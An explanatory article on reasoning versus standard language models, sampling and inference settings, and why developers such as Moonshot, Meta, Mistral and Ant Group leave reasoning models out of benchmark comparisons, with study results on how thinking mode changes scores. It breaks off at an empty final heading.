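# Leaving reasoning models out of general benchmark comparisons, and when inference settings make scores incomparable

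## What is a reasoning model, and what does a benchmark score depend on?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers or automatic tests. Since late 2024, many of the strongest models have been reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps tend to raise scores in mathematics, science and programming, but they require more computation. A standard model, also called a non-reasoning, non-thinking or instruct model, answers without a separate thinking stage. Some developers leave reasoning models out of their benchmark tables, or run them with thinking switched off, arguing that long thinking and special settings give them an advantage over standard models.

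### How a language model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling program picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response or the response reaches a length limit.

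The model's design and the length of the text determine in advance how much arithmetic each round takes. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) counts the multiplications for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Each new token uses every one of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) once, which takes about 1.72 billion multiplications. Relating the new token to about 16,000 earlier ones takes another 1.88 billion. The difficulty of the problem does not change this total. A model can therefore do more computation on a problem only by writing more tokens, so the length of a response is a fair guide to the computation behind it, at least within one model.

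Temperature and top-p govern the pick. Temperature, written T, divides every score before the conversion to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. A low temperature favours the leading candidate, and at temperature 0 the program always takes it, which is called greedy decoding. With top-p, the program then keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the only candidates are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

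| Setting | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 84% | 16% | 0% |

At temperature 0.6, the first two candidates have a combined probability of 97%, so a top-p of 0.95 removes Melbourne. At temperature 1, their combined probability is 91%, and the same top-p would keep all three candidates. The model can still sample Sydney in every row, so it can get the question right on one run and wrong on the next.

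The output limit is the largest number of tokens a model may generate for one question, including its thinking. A response that reaches the limit is truncated, or cut off, usually before it has given an answer, and then counts as wrong. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) tested the reasoning model of that name at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with an output limit of 32,768 tokens.

### How reasoning models differ

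Standard and reasoning models both start from a base model trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To make a standard model, developers typically fine-tune the base model on example answers, then adjust it towards responses that people prefer. To make a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described how this works for R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. The researchers gave the base model a short template with one marked space for reasoning and another for the answer. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule-based program awarded points for a correct final answer and for the right format, and nothing graded the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then rated each attempt against the rest of its group:

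Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts score 1 and the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt then gets a rating of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts. Longer responses, which included checks and fresh starts, succeeded more often. The average response grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length, and accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

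A reasoning model's output therefore has two parts, the thinking tokens and the answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked both kinds of model "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The standard models answered briefly. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, reached a complete and correct solution after 39 tokens but continued to 901. It solved the sum 13 times, using methods that included counting objects, subtracting back, and working in binary and Roman numerals. On average, the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than the standard ones, or about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer.

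That example is extreme, and R1 spent fewer than 100 tokens on "1+1". The extra length is more useful on harder problems. When DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, the model solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. GPT-4o, a standard model from the American company OpenAI, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the gap in accuracy does not measure the effect of thinking alone.

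### From prompting to effort levels

Language models could write out their reasoning steps before reasoning models existed. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got standard models to do this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. One question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only the answers. When the examples also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models tested.

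Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra tokens alone improved accuracy. They had the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before the answer. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps, so the content of the steps mattered, at least in those models. Other researchers found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could replace the worked examples, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts. A standard model can therefore also reason at length if the prompt asks for it, which is one reason standard and reasoning models are hard to tell apart.

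OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, rather than prompted, to produce a long chain of thought before it replies. On the same mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o solved about a tenth. OpenAI found that accuracy rose steadily with test-time compute, the computation spent on answering, not on training. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary.

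DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. By April, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) listed 21 open reasoning models, more than half of them derived directly from R1. On 24 February, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) announced the first hybrid model, a single set of weights that can run with thinking on or off. Programmers could also set a thinking budget, a cap on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking tokens, at any number up to about 128,000.

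In 2026 the usual control is an effort level, a setting that steers how much a model thinks without fixing a number of tokens. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", and each model accepts some of them. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6.1 Sol accepts "low" to "max" but not "none". According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude models skip thinking on simple tasks at "low", almost always think at "high", and think with no constraint on depth at "max". *Reasoning*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, explains how the software translates one scale of levels into each company's own. A tester can therefore request "high" from two companies' models, but this doesn't guarantee the same amount of thinking from both.

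Some models no longer let users turn thinking off. Amazon Web Services warns in *Adaptive thinking* that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error if a user tries to disable thinking or set a fixed budget. These models therefore can't be included in a table that compares models with thinking off.

In an analysis of data up to September 2026, the research group Epoch AI counts every model released after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025 as a reasoning model. By this rough division, the best score on Epoch's index of general capability has risen 14 points a year since o1, while the best score among standard models rose 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The two rates cover different periods, so comparing them does not isolate the contribution of reasoning, but a table without reasoning models now clearly leaves out the most capable models.

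### What goes into a score

Five benchmarks recur in these comparisons:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number; testers commonly pool a year's two papers of 15 problems into one set of 30.
- GPQA Diamond poses doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.
- MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across many subjects, harder than the older MMLU.
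- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems by date, so that testers can pick a recent period.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems in software projects, which the model must fix by editing the code.

The commonest measure is pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt. Because sampling leaves room for chance, one attempt per question gives a noisy figure, and on a set of 30 a single answer moves it by 3.3 points. Testers therefore often run every question k times and average the results, which gives Avg@k:

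Avg@k = (1/N) × Σ (c_q / k)

N is the number of questions, and c_q is the number of correct attempts out of k at question q. A question answered correctly in 48 of 64 attempts adds 0.75 to the sum. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question on AIME and GPQA Diamond and 8 on LiveCodeBench, and published the averages as pass@1. Averaging reduces noise without changing the expected score, but choosing the best or most common of several answers can raise it.

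A score then depends on four things:

score = f(weights, inference settings, harness, questions)

Inference settings are everything the tester chooses when running a trained model: thinking mode, temperature, top-p, output limit, prompt, tools and number of attempts. The harness is the software that sends the model the questions, runs its tool calls, and extracts and marks its answers.

Anthropic's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified show how much a score can change while the model's weights stay the same. The company's test system could run only 489 of the 500 problems. With thinking off and one attempt per problem, the model solved 63.7% of those 489. Counting the other 11 as failures, as Anthropic did for comparison with the official leaderboard, lowers the score to about 62.3%. Anthropic also sampled several attempts per problem, discarded those that broke the project's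 visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. With this method, the score was 70.3% of the 489. Comparing that score with another company's single-attempt result would mean crediting the model with gains that came from the selection procedure.

A comparison meant to be about the models' weights has to hold the other three things fixed or justify each difference. Published results often do neither. Among the 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues listed, the developers' own AIME tests used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens and from 1 to 64 attempts per question, on half a dozen harnesses. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that temperature alone can shift accuracy by up to 15 points. Some differences are justified. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that worked examples in the prompt made the model perform worse, so the MMLU-Pro prompts were rewritten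 to pose the question without any.

Identical settings can also make a comparison unfair. An output limit of 3,000 tokens would seldom affect GPT-4o, which averaged 711 tokens on DeepSeek's contest problems, but it would often cut off R1, which averaged 8,793. The test would then measure R1 under a limit hardly anyone would use. A limit of 32,768 tokens gives both models far more room, but R1 then generates about twelve times as many tokens per problem as GPT-4o to reach its higher score. Developers who leave reasoning models out of their tables are objecting to this second kind of comparison.

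## Who leaves reasoning models out, and are their reasons good?

Developers commonly keep reasoning models out of a comparison in four ways. A developer can omit them from the table, or include hybrid models but run them with thinking off. A developer whose own model comes in both modes can publish a separate table for each. Developers can also claim a rank within a class, such as the best open non-reasoning model, which leaves reasoning models on the leaderboard but out of the claim. Few developers explain the choice, but Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did so in its report on Kimi K2.

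### Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a standard model with downloadable weights, in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) compares it with six rivals. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, are standard models. The other four, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are hybrids, and the team ran them with thinking off "to eliminate additional gains from test-time compute".

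The team used a common temperature and top-p, and capped each answer at 8,192 tokens. It raised the cap to 16,384 for one coding benchmark, a version of SWE-bench Verified in which the model writes a single patch and runs no tests. The scores are averages of 64 attempts per question on AIME and 8 on GPQA Diamond.

The exclusion is consistent with the output limit of 8,192 tokens. R1's average output on DeepSeek's contest problems is longer than that, so a fair test of R1 would have needed a higher limit.

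K2 scored highest of the seven models on AIME 2025 (49.5%, against 46.7% for DeepSeek-V3) and LiveCodeBench (53.7%, against 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4). On SWE-bench Verified with tools, it solved 65.8% of the problems, while both Claude models solved more than 72%.

The common settings did not apply to every score, because the team copied some of the rivals' scores from their developers' own publications, including three of the six on AIME 2025 and four of the six on GPQA Diamond. K2 beat Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond by 75.1% to 74.9%, but the Opus score is one of the copied ones. The team also reported a second SWE-bench Verified score for K2, 71.6%, which it got by sampling several attempts and having a verifier choose among them. This score is in a separate row, next to Anthropic's equivalents. Still, extra attempts use test-time compute, as thinking does, and the team excluded only thinking.

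In November, Moonshot released a reasoning version with very different settings, which it listed in the footnotes to Kimi's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025).

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Same for all models the team ran | 1.0, except 0 on one coding test |
| Limit on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond | 8,192 output tokens | 96,000 thinking tokens |
| Limit on LiveCodeBench | 8,192 output tokens | 128,000 thinking tokens |
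| Attempts per AIME question | 64 | 32 without tools, 16 with Python |
| Rivals | Six models without thinking | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and others |

The new thinking budgets are about 12 to 16 times the old output limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, K2 Thinking could also use search, Python and a web browser. It could take up to 120 steps of up to 48,000 reasoning tokens each, or 5.76 million tokens per question. For the GPT-5 scores it measured itself, the team set the effort level to high.

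Each set of choices suits the model it was made for. But the two tables can't show how much Moonshot's models improved between July and November, because the settings changed along with the weights.

### Tables that omit reasoning models without a reason

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2.5-Max in late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. In its announcement, the team compared the new model with "leading state-of-the-art models", naming DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which is a reasoning model. The team didn't explain why it left reasoning models out, but it did explain why it compared its own base model with open ones. It had no access to the base models behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

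Alibaba cited a ranking that mixed reasoning and non-reasoning models when its own model did well in it. In an article for the company, Crystal Liu reported that Qwen2.5-Max ranked seventh overall on Chatbot Arena, and first in mathematics and coding. Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, is a website where people vote between two anonymous responses.

In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 models Scout and Maverick and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. In a launch statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, compared Maverick with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and Behemoth with GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro. In the statement, he didn't say why he chose these models or whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid, had thinking on. Meta planned a separate reasoning model, according to heise online's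 *Llama 4*.

Others made the missing comparison between Behemoth and reasoning models, and they disagreed about the result. VentureBeat's *Meta's answer to DeepSeek is here* described Behemoth as a threat to R1. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, outclassed Behemoth. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, treats the comparisons in Meta's announcement as marketing claims, separate from the benchmark tables Meta published with the models.

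A more recent case shows how much a model's standing depends on which models it is compared with. In 2026, the American company Arcee AI released a standard model and compared it with a single rival, Llama 4 Maverick from the year before. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* reports that the new model scored higher than Maverick on AIME 2025 (24.0% to 19.3%) but lower on GPQA Diamond (63.3% to 69.8%). *Trinity-Large-Thinking* compares the reasoning version with four newer rivals, including Claude Opus 4.6. The reasoning version's GPQA Diamond score was 13 points higher than the standard model's, at 76.3%, but was the lowest of the five in the table.

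Arcee split its tables between two models, but a developer can also split the results of a single model. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) covers a small hybrid model for phones and reports its results with thinking on and off in separate sections. The lab also used different rivals for each mode, comparing its model with Qwen3-4B on text with thinking on, and with the older Qwen2.5-VL-3B on images with thinking off. The report shows both modes, but a reader can't use it to rank all the models together.

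### Claiming a rank within a class

The clearest example of a rank within one class of models comes from the French company Mistral. Its *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) reports that the standard model Mistral Large 3 entered the LMArena leaderboard in December 2025 in second place among open non-reasoning models and sixth among all open models. Five open models therefore ranked above it, and four of those must have been reasoning models. Because Mistral published both ranks together, the narrower one is not misleading.

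Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, has compared models within the non-reasoning class more than most developers have. In *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), its researchers compared their standard model Ling-1T with four rivals. They turned thinking off in DeepSeek-V3.1, used the standard model Kimi K2, and chose GPT-5's fast version. Thinking can't be turned off in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they set its thinking budget to 128 tokens. On AIME 2025, Ling-1T scored 70.4% and Gemini scored 70.1%. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Without “Thinking”*, Ling-1T led on 22 of 31 benchmarks.

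Ant Group was still making this kind of claim in 2026. It released the weights of a successor on 30 April, CnTechPost reported in *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-1T model, focusing on token efficiency and real-world tasks* (2026). On the model's download page, *Ling-2.6-1T*, the company claimed a significant lead over "non-thinking models" on the 2026 AIME. By August, it had merged its fast and reasoning lines into one model, according to a vendor's page, Opper's *Ling 3.0 Flash*.

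Lambert objects to treating non-reasoning models as a separate class. After the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated the Llama 4 models among the best non-reasoning models, he argued that evaluators should separate tasks instead of models, with one ranking for problems that need reasoning and another for those that don't. In his view, reasoning models often lead even on tasks that don't need reasoning, while standard models rarely lead on tasks that do. If he is right, a reader who only wants the most accurate model doesn't need a non-reasoning class. But a ranking by task still leaves out the cost of each answer, and many arguments for excluding reasoning models are based on cost.

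### Equal computation

The Kimi Team's own reason was about computation. Longer answers take more computation and tend to be more accurate, so a reasoning model's higher score partly reflects how much computation the tester allowed. Switching thinking off is the simplest way to try to compare models at equal computation.

Leaving reasoning models out doesn't mean the remaining models use equal computation, however. The computation per token depends on how many of its weights a model uses. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion for each token and Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion, so for answers of the same length, DeepSeek-V3 does about 1.7 times as many multiplications with its weights. For most closed models, outsiders don't know the figure. Standard models also differ in how much they write. Ant Group's researchers plotted accuracy on AIME 2025 against average response length for six models, all with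 thinking off or close to it, on a scale that runs to 6,000 tokens.

The Kimi Team could reply that a rough limit is better than none. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, no model in its tests could write the tens of thousands of tokens that a reasoning model may use on a hard problem. This is a good reason for the cap but a weaker reason for leaving reasoning models out, because one set to low effort could have competed under the same cap. Ant Group tried something similar when it compared a smaller model, Ling-flash-2.0, with others including GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at low effort. GPT-OSS-120B scored 50.8% on AIME 2025, second to Ling-flash-2.0's 55.8% and ahead of four other models. Including it showed readers how a reasoning model performs when it does little reasoning.

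### The quality of the underlying model

Some readers care more about the underlying model than the finished product. A company that plans to fine-tune an open model, or train it into a reasoning model, wants to know how good it is before that training. Long reasoning can hide the model's weaknesses, and mixing scores from reasoning and non-reasoning modes can make the comparison meaningless.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes testing Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024 before and after further training. With greedy decoding and no thinking, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, and the researchers recorded a success. When they repeated the test with thinking on, as the model is meant to be used, accuracy fell from 45.8% before the training to 22.2% after it. They concluded that most of the apparent gain came from how the test extracted an answer from a single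 response, and that a comparison is valid only within one mode.

This supports reporting the modes separately, but it is also a reason to publish both. Anyone who saw only the results with thinking turned off would have chosen the worse model for normal use.

A test with thinking switched off still measures a finished model in one of its modes, not the base model. Kimi K2 had already gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. According to DeepLearning.AI, chains of thought made up more than 40% of the data in the last part of Ling-1T's initial training. Developers can compare base models by testing them directly. The Kimi Team did this in a separate table, which compares K2's base model with those of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 4 Maverick under identical settings.

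Companies don't release the base models behind their closed products, which is the problem Qwen ran into. The nearest substitute is a test of the finished model with thinking off, and it is reasonable as long as the developer describes it as a substitute.

### Cost and waiting time

Customers pay for tokens and wait while the model writes them. Mistral argues that in practice, the number of tokens matters as much as the size of the model. It reports that its small standard models match or beat comparable models while often writing a tenth as many tokens, and it recommends the reasoning versions where accuracy is the only concern. Ant Group's description in SGLang's *Ling-2.5-1T* makes a similar case, saying that thinking models extend what AI can do and "instant" models make it cheap enough for more people to use.

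The difference in cost can be large. On DeepSeek's contest problems, GPT-4o's answers averaged 711 tokens and R1's averaged 8,793. At Mistral Large 3's price of $1.50 per million output tokens, answers of those lengths would cost about 0.1 cents and 1.3 cents. For a service that handles millions of simple requests a day, a comparison with a model that generates long reasoning may be irrelevant.

Whether a model thinks is an unreliable guide to how much it costs to run. The Kimi Team left Claude Opus 4 out of one coding test because it was too expensive to run even with thinking off. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite an Anthropic result in which Claude Opus 4.5, at medium effort, matched the best SWE-bench Verified score of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. Developers who care about cost can report it next to the score. The Kimi Team's main table has no column for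 tokens, price or time, so a reader can't tell which of the seven models is the best value.

Waiting time is a stronger reason to leave reasoning models out. Some products, such as voice assistants, need an answer almost immediately, and a reasoning model may be too slow, even if its tokens are cheap. A table limited to models that answer within, say, two seconds would serve customers building such products well. It would also exclude some standard models, and might include a fast reasoning model at low effort.

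### Unknown designs

Researchers who want to measure the effect of thinking have another reason to leave some models out. They need two versions of a model that are identical except for thinking, and with closed models they often can't check this.

*From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), a study of Korean professional licensing exams, compared scores with thinking on and off for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for the Qwen3 and EXAONE 4.0 model families, all of which support both modes. It left out the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its o-series reasoning models because its researchers did not know whether the two share an architecture. If o3 does better than GPT-4.1, the cause could be thinking, size or training data. GPT-5 complicates the comparison further because it can send a request to either a fast model or a deeper one.

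This reason is sound for the narrow purpose of finding out what thinking contributes, but it doesn't justify leaving reasoning models out of a general ranking. Someone choosing between two models doesn't need to know why one is better. Developers also routinely compare their own models with closed ones whose design they don't know. For example, the Kimi Team compared K2 with four such models.

### The missing frontier

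The most serious drawback of leaving reasoning models out is that readers may not learn how far a new model is behind the best ones. Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough measure of this gap. The table below compares three standard models with the highest-scoring reasoning model available when each came out.

| Standard model | Score | Best reasoning model at the time | Score | Gap |
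|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025 | 133.4 | o1 | 142.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 11.6 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 140.6 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 6.9 |

The gaps are unlikely to be noise, because Epoch's 90% intervals for the two models don't overlap in any row. The gaps amount to roughly six to ten months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. If standard models had kept improving at their earlier rate of 6 points a year, a ranking of only those models would have fallen another 8 points behind the frontier every year.

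Epoch fitted each trend only to models that set a record when they came out, 13 reasoning models and 10 standard ones. It counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, even Kimi K2 and Llama 4. This doesn't affect the faster trend, for reasoning models, because no standard model has set an overall record since then, but it ends the slower trend, for standard models, early. K2 scored about 3 points above where the slower trend line would have been in July 2025, so standard models may have improved faster than that line suggests.

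The gap also depends on which models a reader can use. All the reasoning models in the table are closed. Someone who needed open weights in July 2025 could have chosen the May version of R1, which scored 142.0 against K2's 140.6, and their intervals overlap. The Kimi Team's exclusion of reasoning models hid much less from that reader.

Moonshot, Meta, Mistral and Arcee all left reasoning models out of a comparison or a headline rank before they had a reasoning version of the model in question. This timing is consistent with excluding reasoning models to avoid losing to them, but it doesn't prove that motive, because a company without a reasoning version also has nothing to enter in a comparison of reasoning models. Ant Group, which had both kinds of model at once, compared Ling-1T with models that did very little reasoning, and its reasoning model Ring-1T with other reasoning models. Ring-1T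 came second in that comparison on almost every benchmark.

The wording of the claims is better evidence. In the summary of its report, the Kimi Team claimed the best performance among open non-thinking models, which is precise. But in the main table, bold type marks the "global SOTA", meaning the best result in the world. K2's 69.6% on AIME 2024 is the highest score in its row, although OpenAI's o1 had solved 74% of the same contest ten months earlier. The restriction to non-thinking models appears elsewhere in the report, so a reader who copies only the table will lose it.

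### A mode that customers may not use

A test with thinking off may also describe a product that few people use. Manohararajah and Thangarasa observe that every frontier model now reasons, and that the strongest open models think by default. Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model, runs at its maximum effort level unless the user changes it. A score for such a model with thinking off is a real measurement, but few buyers need it.

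The measurement isn't possible for some models, such as Claude Fable 5. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) could test only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on a law school entrance exam without thinking, because thinking couldn't be switched off in the other models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used a smaller Gemini model because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has no minimal thinking setting.

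Developers who want a thinking-off comparison can check whether it treats the other models fairly. *CT0* (2026), a report on a model for cybersecurity, includes such a check. All the models in its main chart ran without extended thinking, and the researchers then retested the two largest, alias3-max and Mistral Large 4, with thinking at maximum effort. On 171 subtasks, alias3-max went from 96 correct to 97, and Mistral Large 4 stayed at 93. Alias3-max also went from 13 to 17 complete challenges solved out of 40. That result is less reassuring, but it could be chance because the models had only one attempt per subtask. The check covers only two models and one kind of task, but it gives readers some grounds to trust the main chart.

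Another solution is to publish scores for both modes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a Swiss open model, tests every version with thinking off and with a thinking budget of 32,768 tokens. It lists both sets of scores in the same table as rival reasoning models, which ran in their normal thinking mode. Customers can then use the scores for the mode they plan to run.

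## How much does thinking change a score?

The most direct way to measure the effect of thinking is to run a hybrid model twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. The weights stay the same, so they can't explain the difference. Published results of this kind range from a gain of 57 points on a mathematics contest to a loss of 8 points on a test about other people's beliefs. Comparing two models from one family, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, gives weaker evidence because their training differed.

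### Kimi K2's table with thinking switched on

In the Kimi Team's table, Kimi K2 had the highest AIME 2025 score of the seven models, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, with thinking off, had the lowest, at 24.7%. The same Qwen3 weights scored 81.5% with thinking on, according to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Model | Thinking off | Rank | With Qwen3's thinking on | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 49.5% | 1 | 49.5% | 2 |
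| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 2 | 46.7% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 24.7% | 7 | 81.5% | 1 |

On a set of 30 problems, Qwen3 solved about 7 without thinking and about 24 with it, while K2 solved about 15. Thinking raised Qwen3's score by 56.8 points, more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the original table, and moved it from last place to first.

The new order is incomplete, since K2 could fall further if the table's three other hybrids also used thinking. K2 also had a limit of 8,192 output tokens, while Alibaba allowed Qwen3 up to 38,912 on this contest in both modes. Still, K2's first place clearly depended on the decision to switch off the hybrids' thinking.

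Thinking doesn't always change how models rank. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) found almost no effect in the cybersecurity check described earlier, where alias3-max's lead over Mistral Large 4 grew from three of the 171 subtasks to four. The limit of five steps per subtask may explain this, since longer thinking can't help a model that runs out of steps before it can try its next idea.

### Professional licensing exams

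Most benchmarks fall between these extremes. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,822 multiple-choice questions from the exams for 14 Korean professional licences. It included nine pairs of runs comparing the same model with thinking on and off. Thinking raised average accuracy in all nine, by 2 to 8 points.

The averages hide large differences between professions. The table below gives the change in accuracy, in points, for three of the models.

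| Exam | Qwen3-235B-A22B | EXAONE 4.0 32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant | +13.5 | +10.6 | +10.6 |
| Patent attorney | +11.9 | +9.2 | +11.0 |
| Customs broker | +8.8 | +17.0 | +7.6 |
| Doctor of Korean medicine | +7.6 | +15.6 | +5.6 |
| Pharmacist | +3.0 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Lawyer | +3.3 | −4.0 | +2.7 |
| Judicial scrivener (legal documents) | +5.1 | +2.0 | −5.6 |
| Damage adjuster (insurance claims) | −0.8 | +6.7 | −7.5 |

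Hong and colleagues attribute the gains on the accountancy exam to the calculations it requires. They tested each change for statistical significance across the nine on/off pairs and two added pairs of related models. The gain was significant in nine of the eleven pairs on the accountancy exam, but in only one on the judicial scrivener exam. Claude's losses were not significant, including the largest fall in the table, nine questions out of 120 on the damage adjuster exam.

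The pattern has exceptions. Qwen3-32B scored 2.4 points lower on the accountancy exam with thinking on, and the patent attorney exam, which is also a law exam, showed some of the largest gains. An exam's subject is therefore only a rough guide to how much thinking will help.

One plausible reason for a small gain is that the model doesn't know the facts being tested. If it never learned a rule of Korean law, it can't work the rule out by thinking longer. Local law was a weak point even in the medical exams. Qwen3-235B-A22B answered more than 85% of the pharmacist questions correctly but failed the exam because it scored too low on the law section.

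Most of the licences require at least 40% in every subject as well as 60% overall, so passing depends on more than the average. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 12 exams instead of 10 and EXAONE 4.0 32B passed 6 instead of 3, but Qwen3-14B passed 2 instead of 3, even though its average accuracy rose by 7 points. Someone who needs a model to meet a professional standard could therefore reach a different conclusion from someone who looks only at accuracy.

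Hong and colleagues also varied the thinking budget of Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Overall accuracy rose with the budget in both models, but accuracy on the judicial scrivener and herb pharmacist exams barely changed. A larger budget mostly helped on the exams where thinking was already useful.

### Teaching exams

In *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 10,012 questions from exams for teachers in the United States, China and India. They ran six Qwen models with and without thinking.

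| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.3% | 83.9% | +7.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.8% | 87.1% | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 84.8% | 90.8% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 90.4% | 94.1% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 86.2% | 91.4% | +5.2 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 85.1% | 85.2% | +0.1 |

Within the Qwen3.5 family, thinking raised the larger models' scores less because they had fewer wrong answers left to correct. The 9B model with thinking on still scored higher than the 35B model with thinking off, so a table that mixed the two modes could make the smaller model look better.

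The gain also depended on the kind of question. On basic literacy and knowledge, thinking added 10.8 points to the smallest Qwen3.5 model's score and 4.5 to the largest's. On teaching within a particular subject, it added 7.9 points for the smallest and 4.0 for the largest. On general principles of teaching, it raised or lowered the score by at most 1.3 points at any model size.

Li and colleagues then compared the extra text Qwen3.6 35B wrote when thinking with the change in its score. They divided the questions into 20 groups, and thinking raised its score in 18 of them.

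| Group of questions | Extra characters per answer | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| US mathematics | 3,831 | +26.1 |
| US principles of teaching | 5,823 | +0.9 |
| Chinese structured interview | 5,216 | −1.7 |
| Chinese principles of teaching | 4,491 | −2.1 |

The model added more text to its answers about teaching than to its answers about mathematics, but its teaching score rose far less. Two language models marked the interview answers, so that result calls for some caution, although their marks agreed fairly well with human experts' marks on a sample of 500 written responses.

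This analysis conflicts with the model's overall scores. The only two groups that lost points came from the Chinese exams, so every Indian group should have gained. But in the main results, the model's score on the Indian exams fell from 77.1% to 76.6% with thinking on. The two sets of figures can't describe the same runs, so the 26-point gain in mathematics is uncertain. The weak effect on questions about teaching is better supported, because it also appears in the Qwen3.5 models' results.

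### Questions about other people's beliefs

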